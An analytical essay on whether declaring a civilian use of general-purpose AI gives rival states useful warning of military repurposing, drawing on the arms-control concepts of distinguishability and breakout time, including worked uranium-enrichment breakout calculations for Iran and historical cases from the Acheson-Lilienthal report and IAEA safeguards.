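# How much warning a declared civilian use of general-purpose AI gives a rival state

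## What a declaration of civilian use tells a rival, and why time matters

A declaration of civilian use is a state's statement to other states that it uses an AI model, or a set of models, for civilian purposes such as running a tax office or planning freight. States that compete over advanced AI cannot see into each other's data centres, and each has reason to suspect that the other's models serve its armed forces. A declaration is meant to reassure a rival by supplying some of the missing information. The main objection is that this information may not stay true for long. A general-purpose model can do many jobs, and whoever controls it can change its job with new instructions, a little more training or new software around it. If that takes hours, a rival who relied on the declaration may learn of the change too late to respond. A declaration's value as a warning therefore depends on several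 lengths of time, each of which an analyst can estimate.

Diplomats class such declarations as confidence-building measures. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes these as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate, in the hope that fewer crises escalate by accident. The United States and the Soviet Union used them during the Cold War. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and on a continuing dialogue about AI. Lonergan classes both as confidence-building measures rather than arms control because they don't restrict anyone's AI development and can't be enforced or verified. Such measures can work only through the information they supply, so it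 matters how long that information stays accurate.

### Two kinds of transparency

Under use-based transparency, a state tells others what it does with an AI model and who operates it. Under capability-based transparency, it tells them what the model can do, or what computing power and models the state has.

The best-known commitment about use was made in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (2024) readout. The commitment covers only that decision and does not limit how capable either state's models may become. It also names no system and provides no way to check compliance. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a policy paper from the University of Pennsylvania, says that governments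 have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons, but have yet to renounce one formally.

A broader commitment followed two years later. After a summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI, and that AI should not undertake major military action on its own (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The Lima and Shenzhen commitments show that the two governments can agree on statements about use while they compete hard over capability, but neither is a full declaration of civilian use, which would identify particular models and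 their purposes.

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper written at OpenAI, suggests a form of capability-based transparency in which states run structured tests on each other's models, much as members of the Open Skies Treaty flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Such tests would reveal much more than a declaration of use. Hickey expects that a state would keep the result to itself if the tests showed that its model could spot a mobile nuclear launcher on the move, and it is hard to imagine otherwise. However, a declared use lasts only until somebody in charge decides differently. Abilities tend to be more stable, though light retraining can change them too.

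### What a general-purpose model is, and how to redirect it

A general-purpose model, which Hickey calls a "foundation model", is a large machine-learning system that developers train on a very broad body of data and then use for many tasks. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the model learns general patterns by processing vast amounts of text and other material and practising tasks such as predicting the next word in a sentence. Pre-training produces a file of numbers called the weights. Whoever holds the weights can copy the model, run it and train it further. Narrower systems, such as those that steer cars, are of little use outside their one job, but a general-purpose model can be adapted to a new job with little extra work, which complicates declarations of civilian use.

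There are three ways to move a model to a new task. One is prompting, where the user writes new instructions in ordinary language. Hickey mentions that an intelligence service could use a customer-support language model for analysis. If the model is already good enough at analysis, it may need only new instructions.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller set of examples. It needs far less data than pre-training, so it costs far less. Fine-tuning on satellite and sensor data could teach a general object-recognition model to pick out an adversary's missile movements. If a developer has published the weights, anyone can also use fine-tuning to remove the safety training that makes the model refuse certain requests.

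The third way is to build a new scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps to follow. A model can plan deliveries for a supermarket chain partly because its scaffold connects it to the chain's stock records and road maps. If a new scaffold connected the model to an army's depots instead, it could do much of the same planning for the army.

Fine-tuning alters a model's weights, but changing its prompts or scaffold does not. An inspector could therefore confirm that a state was running exactly the model it had declared and still not know whether the prompts or scaffold had changed since the week before.

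### Telling civilian from military use

Political scientists use the term distinguishability for how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. The idea grew out of work on the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, frightens its neighbours into arming too, and ends up no safer. In "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978), Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on the balance between offence and defence, meaning whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it, and on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can buy defensive arms and its neighbours will recognise them as defensive. The danger is worst when states can't tell the weapons apart and the attacker has the advantage.

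Hickey asks whether a state should interpret another state's stock of advanced chips as offensive or defensive. The observing state cannot sensibly apply Jervis's distinction between the two until it knows whether the chips serve a military purpose at all.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose 2023 framework Hickey extends, address that earlier question. In their account, distinguishability depends on a technology's physical properties, how states develop it, where and how they deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. Conversion speed matters most for declarations because other states may notice a conversion from civilian to military use while it is happening, and a slow conversion gives them more time to do so.

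Their second dimension is integration, meaning how widely and deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy both use the technology. When distinguishability is low, a rival monitoring an agreement cannot tell military from civilian uses at a distance, so it has to look closely, often from inside the building. When integration is also high, that close look exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

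States have coped with technologies whose civilian and military forms are hard to tell apart, and with technologies that are widely integrated. Civilian and military nuclear plants look much alike, but nuclear technology has only a few uses, so governments could admit inspectors without exposing the rest of their forces. Ships have many uses, but battleships are easy to tell from freighters, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could do without inspectors. When a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely integrated, the rival needs intrusive access, and the other state has the strongest reasons to refuse it. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a dead zone. They examined twenty-four weapons technologies and placed five in the dead zone for at least part of each technology's history. Only one of the five, biotechnology, produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons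 Convention, and it had serious verification problems.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well. This is an extrapolation, because their case selection excludes technologies that merely enable other weapons, as AI mostly does. Their reasoning still seems to apply, because the signs of a model's end use are inside software that no state wants to show. For such technologies, they suggest that states manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities, which is close to arguing for commitments about use. They also concede a drawback of this approach, that others can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

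### Hickey's four stages

Hickey asks the question separately at four stages in the life of a model: its inputs, its capabilities, the system that developers build around it, and its deployment. The stages overlap because developers often keep fine-tuning a model after release. The table gives Hickey's rating for each component.

| Stage | Component | How easily an outsider can tell civilian from military use |
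|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data | Low |
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very low |
| Inputs | Computing power | Low to medium |
| Capabilities | Generality | Falls as models generalise better |
| Capabilities | Knowledge of particular fields | Falls as abilities in key fields improve |
| Capabilities | Uncertainty about abilities | Falls as uncertainty grows |
| System | Hardware | High |
| System | Software | Medium |
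| System | Information environment | Medium |
| Deployment | Specialisation | Rises if civilian and military versions grow apart |
| Deployment | Spillover | Falls if civilian advances carry over to military ones |

Inputs rate worst, although Hickey also considers them the least threatening in themselves. Algorithms are closely guarded, and the weights fit into files small enough to move without much chance of detection. Computing power rates somewhat better because it is physical. A single company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines behind the most advanced chips, and a big training run uses power and water and gives off heat, which satellites and sensors might pick up. A rival could infer from these signs that a state is training a large model, but not why, because the same machines can simulate the climate or a military campaign. Fine-tuning data would reveal more,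 since a rival could learn a lot about a state's plans from its collection of missile photographs, but the rival would first have to see the data.

At the capabilities stage, civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish because the same general capabilities serve both. Long-term planning, for example, is as useful to a retailer as to a general staff. Analysts can know a missile's range, but a model's capabilities are harder to establish because developers discover them through testing, and armed forces test in secret.

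A rival can judge a system's purpose most easily from its hardware. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile-defence system that works against short- and medium-range missiles but poorly against longer-range ones. In 2009 Vladimir Putin could support an Aegis deployment because it plainly addressed Iran and did little against Russia's own missiles. Such physical limits are why Hickey later prefers restricting weapons platforms to restricting models. Software is harder to judge, because whether a program is civilian or military depends largely on who is using it. Changes in the information environment could help or hurt, since models make convincing fakes easier to produce but also help analysts sift satellite images and sensor data for signs of what a rival is doing.

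Hickey proposes a conversion rate for deployment, *y*/*x*, where an improvement of *x* per cent in civilian models produces an improvement of *y* per cent in military capability. The closer the ratio is to 1, the harder it is to tell the two uses apart. If a 20 per cent civilian gain yielded a 2 per cent military gain, the ratio would be 0.1 and the uses would still be fairly easy to tell apart. Nobody has a unit for measuring "per cent of military capability", so the ratio is more useful as a way of thinking than as a statistic.

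The ratio reflects what Hickey calls convertibility costs: research for the specific military application, combining the model with military hardware, testing it in military conditions, and making it work with existing defence systems. Time is one of these costs, and Hickey argues that the longer conversion takes, the easier it is for others to distinguish civilian from military use. The paper does not estimate how many days any stage takes, and its eleven ratings are one researcher's judgement, not measurements. Five of them give only a direction of change instead of a fixed grade.

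Writing in July 2024, Hickey thought models were very limited in their ability to cause harm and too unreliable for many military settings, judged the conversion ratio to be low, and observed that every company producing frontier models was American. Much of that is now out of date. By November 2026, Lonergan had referred to recent demonstrations of AI tools on the battlefields of Ukraine and the Middle East, and Bessent had complained, in the report AsiaOne carried, about "dangerous" Chinese models and their part in cyberattacks. By Hickey's reasoning, better and more general models make civilian and military uses harder to tell apart, so the ratings at the capabilities stage should look worse now than in 2024.

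### The argument in steps

The objection to declarations of civilian use can now take a more exact form.

1. From a declaration of civilian use, a rival learns what a state is doing with a model at the time of the declaration. The declaration does not restrict what the model can do.
2. Whoever holds a general-purpose model can redirect it to a military task within hours, by prompting, fine-tuning or scaffolding.
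3. Once the model can do the military task, little further work separates the state from the military advantage that the rival fears.
4. The rival needs longer than this to discover the change and make its answer effective.
5. A warning is useful only if the rival can make its answer effective before the other state gains the advantage.
6. **Therefore:** a declaration of civilian use gives a rival little or no useful warning.

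The conclusion follows from the five premises, so any disagreement must be about the premises. The first is nearly true by definition. For the second, Hickey gives good reasons to think that redirection requires few resources, but they aren't evidence that it takes only hours.

The third premise looks the easiest to challenge. Perry World House argues that AI's military consequences depend more on organisations than on what any one model can do, and that armed forces absorb new technology so slowly that the relevant capabilities stay in flux for years. Hickey's list of convertibility costs suggests the same. But this is a judgement about whole armed forces. A small cyber unit with its own programmers may have far less to absorb, and the rival may be worried only about that unit.

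As for the fourth premise, a rival's chances of noticing depend on who is looking and with what access, and the present US–Chinese arrangements provide no verification. The fifth is a little strict, since a state that learns of a breach late can still limit the damage or retaliate, but it captures what people usually want from a warning. The argument is only about warning, so even if all five premises hold, a declaration might have other uses, for example as a public promise that is embarrassing to break.

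### Counting the days

Repurposing latency is the time from a decision to redirect a model until it performs the new task usefully. (Writers on nuclear weapons use "latency" to mean a state's standing ability to build a weapon.) Fielding time is the time an organisation needs to put the redirected model to work, including approvals, data connections, testing and staff training.

Breakout time is a term from nuclear arms control, where it means how quickly a state could produce the material for a bomb. More generally, it is the time from a state's decision to break a commitment until it reaches a stated threshold. For AI, breakout time always includes repurposing latency, but it includes fielding time only if the threshold requires it, so the choice of threshold can greatly change the result. For example, one threshold might be a model that can draft a good attack plan on a test computer,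 and another might be a headquarters that can fight with such plans.

Two delays fall on the rival's side. Detection delay is the time from the start of the breakout until the rival knows of it. Response delay is the time the rival then needs to make its answer effective, whether the answer is moving troops or repairing a vulnerable network. What remains is the usable warning:

usable warning = breakout time − detection delay − response delay

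If the result is zero or less, the warning comes too late. The declaration is not a term in the formula, but it gives the rival a baseline, so that a sign of military use counts as a breach rather than another ambiguous fact.

In a hypothetical case, a state declares that a model plans freight for its railways, then decides to use it to plan troop movements. Its engineers need 2 days to redirect the model. The army needs another 40 to connect its databases, approve the system and train its planners. If the threshold is the point when an army headquarters can use the plans in operations, and the steps happen in sequence, breakout time is 42 days. The rival finds out on day 25 and needs 10 days to reposition its own forces. Usable warning is 42 − 25 − 10, or 7 days.

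If the engineers do their part in 2 hours instead of 2 days, the warning shrinks to a little over 5 days, a smaller change than the phrase "within hours" might suggest. The warning changes far more if the engineers still take 2 days but the threshold is lowered to a model that produces sound troop plans, whether or not any headquarters can use them yet. Breakout time then drops to 2 days and the warning to minus 33 days, which means the rival's forces are in position more than a month too late.

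## How breakout time is calculated for a nuclear programme

Analysts estimate nuclear breakout time by dividing the amount of enrichment work required by the rate at which a country can do it. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors contains between 3 and 5 per cent, and a standard nuclear weapon needs about 90 per cent. Gas centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for weapons, so a country with a civilian fuel plant already has machines that could make the material for a bomb.

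Anyone can repeat the calculation with a few numbers: how much uranium-235 a bomb takes, how much uranium the country already has and at what enrichment, how many centrifuges it runs, and how much enrichment work each one does in a year. People mostly dispute these inputs rather than the arithmetic.

### One bomb's worth of uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear plants, calls roughly one bomb's worth of material a "significant quantity". Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For highly enriched uranium, meaning 20 per cent uranium-235 or more, the amount is 25 kg of uranium-235. At 90 per cent enrichment, that is about 27.8 kg of uranium (25 ÷ 0.9).

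The significant quantity allows for losses in manufacturing, so it is not the smallest amount that can explode, and Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, corrects writers who treat it that way. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an advisory group proposed the IAEA's values in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and they have been hard to change since. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's 8 kg. Moore points out that if the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its member states would have to pay for the extra inspections.

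### Measuring the work

A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride, a gas of uranium and fluorine, so that the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift outwards. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are so close in mass that one centrifuge separates them only slightly. Engineers therefore link many centrifuges in chains called cascades, as the Belfer Center's *The Iran War* explains. Uranium enters a cascade as feed and leaves in two streams: the product, which has a higher proportion of uranium-235 than the feed, and the tails, which have a lower one.

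The change in percentage is a poor guide to how much work the machines have done. In 1941 the physicist Paul Dirac found a better measure, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* describes. Dirac gave any batch of uranium a value, equal to its mass multiplied by a function of its enrichment. Separative work is the value of the product plus the value of the tails, minus the value of the feed. If x is the fraction of uranium-235 and ln is the natural logarithm, the function is:

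V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the uranium approaches either pure isotope, so the formula gives credit for clean tails as well as for rich product. Analysts count the result in separative work units, or SWU. Let p, t and f be the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, tails and feed. No uranium disappears along the way, so these fractions also fix the masses, by an equation that Energy Education's *Separative work unit* sets out:

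feed per kg of product = (p − t) / (f − t)

tails per kg of product = feed per kg of product − 1

SWU per kg of product = V(p) + (tails per kg × V(t)) − (feed per kg × V(f))

The table works through two cases, both ending at 90 per cent.

| Step | From natural uranium, tails of 0.4% | From 60% uranium, tails of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Feed fraction, f | 0.00711 | 0.60 |
| V(p) | 1.758 | 1.758 |
| V(t) | 5.473 | 0.832 |
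| V(f) | 4.869 | 0.081 |
| Feed per kg of product | 288.1 kg | 1.75 kg |
| Tails per kg of product | 287.1 kg | 0.75 kg |
| SWU per kg of product | 170.4 | 2.24 |
| SWU per bomb (27.8 kg) | about 4,730 | about 62 |
| Feed per bomb | about 8,000 kg | about 49 kg |

In the second column, the calculation for one kilogram is 1.758 + (0.75 × 0.832) − (1.75 × 0.081) = 2.24. The result in the first column is the difference between two large numbers, so anyone checking it should carry at least three decimal places.

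Simon Henderson, in a Washington Institute article, gets the same 170.42 SWU per kilogram from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA deputy director-general, rounds the work for one bomb to 5,000 SWU in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015). The exact total depends on how much uranium-235 operators leave in the tails. If they leave 0.3 per cent instead of 0.4, they use less natural uranium but do more work, about 5,400 SWU.

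Tails of 20 per cent, as in the second column, are wasteful because they still count as highly enriched uranium, but a state in a hurry might accept the waste. If it reduced the tails to 0.4 per cent, it would need 42 kg of feed for a bomb instead of 49, but about 122 SWU instead of 62. Both amounts of work are less than 3 per cent of 4,730 SWU.

### Why the stockpile matters so much

The next table keeps the tails at 0.4 per cent throughout and changes only the starting material.

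| Starting enrichment | Uranium-238 atoms per atom of uranium-235 | SWU still needed per kg at 90% | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 140 | 170.4 | None |
| 3.67% | 26 | 63.3 | 63% |
| 19.75% | 4 | 17.7 | 90% |
| 60% | 0.7 | 4.4 | 97% |

Enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent takes nearly two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons-grade, at 90 per cent. The second column shows part of the reason. In natural uranium, about 140 atoms of uranium-238 accompany each atom of uranium-235. The centrifuges must remove about 113 of them to reach 3.67 per cent, and only about 26 more to reach 90 per cent. Enriching to 20 per cent takes 90 per cent of the work, a share that the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) also gives.

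Most of the work on a bomb can therefore be done openly, as permitted civilian enrichment. Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser of Princeton call low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work", a phrase quoted in a 2015 Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) essay against the Iran deal. A country can build up that store for years without breaking any commitment and begin the forbidden part only at the end.

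A stockpile can shorten breakout more than any plausible number of extra machines. If a country starts from 60 per cent enriched uranium instead of natural uranium, and accepts leaving more uranium-235 in the tails, it cuts the enrichment work by a factor of about 76. To save as much time with machines alone, a country with 5,000 centrifuges would need about 380,000.

Breakout time depends on how much enrichment work the stockpile still needs and how fast the plant can do it. In Henderson's example, a plant that does 6,000 SWU a year starts with uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent. Each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium then takes 17.7 SWU, so the plant can produce about 339 kg a year. That is enough for twelve bombs, so producing the material for the first takes a month.

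### How the 2015 deal bought a year

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran concluded in 2015 with the United States, five other powers and the European Union, reduced both Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium and the number of centrifuges in use. According to *Uranium*, a chapter in a Belfer Center guide to the agreement, before the deal Iran had about 9,900 first-generation centrifuges (IR-1s) enriching uranium, almost as many idle, and 7.6 tonnes of low-enriched uranium gas. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 IR-1s for ten years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. For fifteen years it also limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent and the stockpile to 300 kg.

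Before the deal, Iran had enough low-enriched uranium for about six bombs, so it could have started a breakout from that stockpile. Enriching enough for one bomb would have taken 63.3 × 27.8, or about 1,760 SWU. Heinonen estimates that an IR-1 produces between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. At the higher rate, 9,900 machines would have taken 1,760 ÷ 9,900 years, or 2.1 months.

The 300 kg of gas permitted under the deal would have contained only about 200 kg of uranium, and a bomb takes about 760 kg at 3.67 per cent. Iran would have had to make up the difference from natural uranium. Enriching natural uranium to 3.67 per cent takes about 3.9 SWU per kilogram of enriched uranium, so the permitted stockpile would have saved about 790 SWU and left about 3,940 still to do.

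| Case | Work for one bomb | IR-1s running | Months at 1 SWU a year each | Months at 0.75 SWU a year each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 1,760 SWU | 9,900 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Fewer machines only | 1,760 SWU | 5,060 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Smaller stockpile only | 3,940 SWU | 9,900 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Both, as in the deal | 3,940 SWU | 5,060 | 9.3 | 12.5 |

Either limit alone would have roughly doubled breakout time, and together they more than quadrupled it. At the lower machine rate, the result is close to the Obama administration's claim that the deal lengthened breakout time from two or three months to about twelve.

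The match is partly luck, because other analysts chose different inputs. Heinonen thought that if Iran had switched on its idle IR-1s before the deal, it could have produced enough uranium for a bomb in four to six weeks. The Belfer guide also assumes that every installed machine is running, but gives two to three months. Its estimate of a year under the deal is based on the IR-1s' past performance, which was well below their theoretical capacity. It also takes into account that Iran had not arranged its cascades to make weapons-grade uranium. For a proposed deal with 6,500 centrifuges and 500 kg of gas, Heinonen expected only seven or eight months.

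Negotiators wanted a year of breakout time because other countries needed time to notice a breach and respond. Heinonen expected the IAEA to detect an open breach within two weeks at worst, and its board to need another week or two for formal action. A concealed breach would take much longer to establish. Laboratories would need at least two months to analyse the samples inspectors collect from surfaces in the plants, and a second round of samples and explanations would take at least another month. With a year of breakout time, three months of detection would leave nine for the response. Heinonen, working with shorter breakout times, saw only three or four months left to act.

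The extra time shrank after the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019. By June 2020, according to the Arms Control Association, estimates had fallen to between three and six months. The Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* reports that by June 2025 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within days, because it had a large stock enriched to 60 per cent. The calculation gives a similar result, since even the 5,060 old centrifuges that the deal allowed could do the required 62 SWU in four and a half days.

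### Enough material is not yet a weapon

All these figures measure the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. At that point the uranium is usually still a gas. Engineers must then turn it into metal, shape a core and assemble explosives around it. If they want to put the bomb on a missile, they must also make it small enough to fit and sturdy enough to survive the flight.

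The IAEA's glossary puts the time needed to turn highly enriched uranium compounds into finished metal parts at one to three weeks. This estimate generously assumes that the state has already built and tested everything it needs, including the non-nuclear parts, and it excludes final assembly. The agency uses such conversion times to decide how often to inspect. Conversion times are about as short for separated plutonium, which is why its civilian use caused a long dispute over whether inspectors could give timely warning at all.

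Reports often confuse the time needed to produce enough material for a weapon with the time needed to build the weapon. In May 2026 a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, reported that Iran would need about nine months to a year to build a weapon. The estimate had been three to six months before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in the summer of 2025. Three anonymous sources familiar with the assessments said it had not changed since that summer, even though a second war began in February 2026. That war had concentrated on conventional military targets.

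The twelve months in the 2015 deal covered only the time Iran would need to produce the uranium for a bomb, while the 2026 estimate also includes the time to make the weapon. The similar figures therefore don't show that bombing put Iran back roughly where the deal had kept it. The two measures can differ greatly. According to the Arms Control Association, a leaked Israeli assessment in 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to make the material and about two years to build a bomb.

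Allies with much the same intelligence can also disagree about breakout time because they have different weapons in mind. Before the 2025 strikes, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, American analysts estimated that Iran would need one or two weeks for the uranium and at least three months for a deliverable weapon. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought Iran could build a crude device in fifteen days. CSIS attributes the difference largely to what each side counted as a weapon.

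CSIS also gives two estimates of how long Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb after the strikes. If Iran could still reach its stockpile and had centrifuges hidden elsewhere, it might need one to three months. Most of that time would be spent installing nine cascades of advanced centrifuges, which might take six weeks. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb would take only five to ten days. If the uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent was destroyed or out of reach, the estimate rises to at least six to twelve months. CSIS calls any such estimate highly speculative, but the stockpile again accounts for most of the difference between the two.

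### What inspectors can no longer check

The last good figures for that stockpile are from June 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June, when the bombing began, Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg at up to 60 per cent. The 60 per cent material would be enough for nine bombs at 49 kg each or, with the cleaner tails, for ten at 42 kg each, the number the agency also gives. A state in a hurry would use 49 kg a bomb, which yields one bomb fewer but halves the enrichment work.

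Nobody outside Iran can confirm that the uranium is still where it was, and by June 2026 the IAEA could not report the stockpile's size, composition or location. The agency calls this a loss of "continuity of knowledge", which Al-Monitor (2026) explains as losing track of material after too long without oversight. Inspectors might recover some of that knowledge if they could find and measure the uranium.

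The number of centrifuges is harder to establish. Since February 2021, inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make and assemble them. Iran removed the remaining surveillance equipment in June 2022, and the IAEA (2025) judges that it cannot recover the knowledge of centrifuge production and stocks that it lost as a result. If inspectors returned, they could count the centrifuges in a hall but could not rule out others elsewhere.

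There may also be an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. Iran declared one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. Satellite images had shown regular traffic around the entrance.

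IAEA inspections had not resumed at the bombed sites by late November. Iran told the agency that talks about them could not proceed under threat of American attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Between the start of the second war in February 2026 and mid-November, the IAEA inspected only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. On 19 November, at the agency's board, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

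Analysts calculating Iran's breakout time now have to guess both how much enrichment work remains and how fast Iran can do it. In the Arms Control Association's worst case, Iran has already moved uranium enriched to 60 per cent to a small secret plant with advanced centrifuges, and breakout would take only weeks. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but inspectors cannot rule it out.

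### Are the estimates worth making?

Critics of breakout estimates object first to the threshold of one bomb's worth of uranium. FPRI argues that this amount would be of little use to Iran, because testing its only bomb would leave it with none, and without a test it could not be sure the design worked. Iran would want enough for at least two bombs and perhaps more than three. On the figures above, enough for two would have taken about 21 months under the deal at the higher machine rate, compared with 9.3 months for one. The Belfer guide notes that the threshold may also be too high, since a state could in theory make a bomb with less than 25 kg of uranium-235. The threshold is therefore arbitrary, but it doesn't obviously make breakout estimates too short or too long.

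A second complaint is that many estimates describe the worst case, in which the centrifuges work perfectly and Iran succeeds at its first attempt to make weapons-grade uranium. In real programmes, machines break and material is wasted. The Arms Control Association adds that breakout time measures capacity, not intention. Iran's breakout time shrank after 2019 without any sign that its leaders had decided to build a weapon, and it had been close to zero for more than a year when Israel attacked in 2025. A short estimate can make a strike look urgent even when nobody has started a breakout.

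Secret sites are the more serious problem, because they make the official estimate of breakout time too long. American intelligence agencies have long thought that if Iran built a weapon, it would more likely use undeclared plants, which analysts call a sneak-out. Heinonen recalls that the Soviet centrifuge programme went unnoticed for years and that North Korea's advanced centrifuge plant came as a surprise. A thousand second-generation machines, each doing 5 SWU a year, would have almost as much enrichment capacity as the whole permitted plant at Natanz. If Iran had hidden that many during the deal, its breakout time would have been 4.7 months instead of 9.3.

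FPRI also doubts that a stockpile limit can hold. Iran would have to keep giving up the low-enriched uranium it continued to produce, and it could invent a technical fault or a transport delay while the stock grew. FPRI questions the goal of having more time as well, because American or Israeli aircraft would need only a few weeks to attack the plants, and it sees little reason to expect diplomacy to succeed once a breakout is under way. That argument is fair for a government already racing for a bomb, but weaker where inspectors have found something ambiguous and governments need months to establish what it means.

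Defenders can concede much of this and still use the estimates to compare agreements. The Belfer guide calls breakout time a benchmark for enrichment capacity, and an inaccurate benchmark can still be useful for comparison if its errors are similar each time. If a bomb needs 20 kg of uranium-235 instead of 25, breakout time at the higher machine rate falls from 2.1 months to 1.7 before the deal, and from 9.3 months to 7.1 under it. Either way, breakout time is a little more than four times as long under the deal as before it.

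The comparison is less reliable if Iran has hidden centrifuges. With a thousand secret second-generation machines in both cases, breakout takes 1.4 months before the deal and 4.7 months under it. The deal still more than triples the time, but a government that had planned on a full year to respond would have less than half that.

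## Earlier cases where a declared use could be switched quickly

Iran's breakout time depends on how much more enrichment its uranium needs. Plutonium already separated from used reactor fuel at a civilian plant needs no enrichment, so a country can truthfully declare it as future fuel and still be only weeks from having bomb parts. Announced military exercises and the airliners of the 1930s raised a similar worry. In each case, governments had to choose between trusting a declared purpose and limiting what the other side could have.

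### Civilian plutonium

Some of the uranium in a reactor turns into plutonium. Reprocessing plants dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium. Power companies can mix it with uranium to make mixed oxide (MOX) fuel, and weapon makers can use the same plutonium.

Before anyone had built a nuclear power station, American officials worried that a declared civilian nuclear programme could quickly be switched to making bombs. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) considered a treaty under which each country would develop atomic energy as it liked, promise not to make bombs and admit inspectors. They unanimously rejected it because peaceful and military programmes do the same things for much of their course, so inspectors would have to judge the operators' good faith. One type of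 enrichment plant alone might need 300 inspectors. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and would not know how to look for a factory whose design they had never heard of.

The consultants proposed that an international authority should own the uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material, and that individual countries should run safer activities under licence. Any country that built its own enrichment plant would then be in breach, whatever it said the plant was for, so inspectors would have to find the plant but not prove its purpose.

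A country might still seize the authority's plants on its soil. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the consultants called a seizure an instantaneous danger signal. They thought the country would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to influence a war, a much higher threshold than making a single bomb. They also wanted to spread the plants among countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would still have plants of their own.

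Part of the plan relied on "denaturing", which meant making plutonium or uranium unsuitable for weapons by mixing in another isotope. The consultants expected that a country diverting the denatured fuel from one power reactor would need two or three years to make a few bombs. Within weeks, twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including two of the consultants, qualified this estimate in a State Department press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They wrote that building plants to remove the added isotope would take one to three years, but a country that already had such plants might need only "some months".

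The Soviet Union rejected the American proposal based on this work. Thirty years later, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out in *Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules* (1976) that governments had come to rely on the arrangement the consultants had thought unworkable, in which countries ran the dangerous plants themselves and inspectors checked the accounts.

### Detection within a month

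The IAEA estimates how long it would take to convert plutonium, as well as uranium, into metal bomb parts. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) also gives goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. The last column below compares the conversion times with these goals, counting a month as 30 days and assuming that inspectors take all the time the goal allows.

| Material diverted | Time to make metal parts | Detection goal | How long after the parts are ready |
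|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month | 20–23 days |
| Plutonium oxide or fresh MOX fuel | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | 9–23 days |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | Up to 2 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year | Up to 9 months |

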